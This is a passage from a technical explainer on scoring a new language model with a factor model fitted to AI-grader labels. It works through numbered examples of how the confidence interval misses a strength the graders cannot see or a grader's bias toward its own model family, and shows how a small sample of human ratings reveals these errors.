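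AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It has the same form as prediction-powered inference but uses predictions learned from the older models instead of grader scores. With 50 questions, its advantage shrank from 30% for similar models to 13% for stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW and the other learned methods tended to have larger errors when a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers was less like those of the older models.

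These results don't transfer directly to the factor model. Zhang and colleagues' new models had true marks on 50 to 200 questions, whereas here the new model has no human ratings but has grader labels on every output. If its answers are better, the labels can reflect that on every prompt, so the factor model doesn't have to infer the improvement from a small sample. However, the relationship between grader labels and human ratings may change at the top of the range. For example, if graders give both good and excellent answers the highest mark, the labels will understate how much people prefer a model whose answers are excellent.

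### Two errors that the interval would miss

A new model's score gets its interval from the same formula as any other model's, even though the human ratings used can all be for other models. A model that no human has rated can therefore have as narrow an interval as one with hundreds of human ratings.

Suppose the human weights come from 200 votes between A and B, split evenly between prompts 1 and 2. On prompt 1, C's predicted lead over A is 1.38 − 1.56 = −0.18, with a margin of ±0.13.

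Suppose that C also gets obscure dates right, which no earlier model did, and that the graders can't tell right dates from wrong ones. People who check the dates value this at 0.5 on prompt 1, so C's true lead is 0.32. The grader labels don't change, so the estimated abilities, the prediction and the margin don't change either.

In the second case, C has no new strength but comes from the grader's family, and the grader scores it 0.3 too high on both prompts. The implied grader scores rise to 1.02 and 1.50. The fit can match these scores only with higher abilities, so the estimates are 1.30 and 0.73 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

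| | Predicted lead over A | True lead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | −0.18 ± 0.13 | −0.18 |
| New strength that graders miss | −0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Grader favours C | 0.61 ± 0.32 | −0.18 |

A grader bias of 0.3 causes an error of 0.79 in the estimated human score. The grader gives factor 1 little weight, so a small increase in the grader's score leads to a large increase in the estimate of that ability, which people weight heavily. The margin is wider than before only because the estimated abilities are larger, and the interval is still far from the true value.

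If the graders' labels reflect a strength of C's that no human-rated model has, a wide interval could be a warning sign. When the evaluator refits the first stage with C's labels and one factor captures only that strength, the human ratings can't determine that factor's weight, so the interval becomes extremely wide. The interval won't widen for this reason if the evaluator keeps the old factors or if the new fit spreads the strength across several factors.

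The leave-one-out test is a weak check for whether graders favour models from their own family. When the test withheld one of the two Gemini models in the Arena data, the fit still used human votes on the other, which might have helped it correct for any such bias in the Gemini graders. An evaluator scoring the first model from a family would have no human votes on that family.

### What a small human check would reveal

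If the errors in the table applied to every prompt, 100 human votes between C and A would have about a 65% chance of revealing the missed strength and an 86% chance of revealing the favouritism. If humans rated single outputs instead, rating 100 randomly chosen outputs from C would give its average the same ±0.2 margin as in the four-model example.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues where ANCHOR's assumptions held, 500 grader comparisons of the new model gave a typical error of 0.095, while using 150 human votes instead gave 0.177. On the real Arena votes, where the assumptions may not hold, ANCHOR's error was 0.182. This rough comparison suggests that a score from graders alone is about as accurate as one from 150 human votes. The human votes also have the advantage of not being affected by any grader bias for or against the new model.

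An evaluator who can collect human ratings for 100 randomly chosen outputs from C can still use the factor model's predictions, because prediction-powered inference can correct C's predicted average for both kinds of error. The evaluator could also use the ratings to fit a single offset for C, like Polyrating's offsets for graders. That would remove an error that is the same on every prompt, but if C is unusually strong only on questions about dates, its predicted scores on those questions would still be too low. If 20 of 1,000 prompts ask about dates, a random sample of 100 outputs would include about two answers to them, so an evaluator who suspects a particular strength should have people rate extra outputs where it would show.
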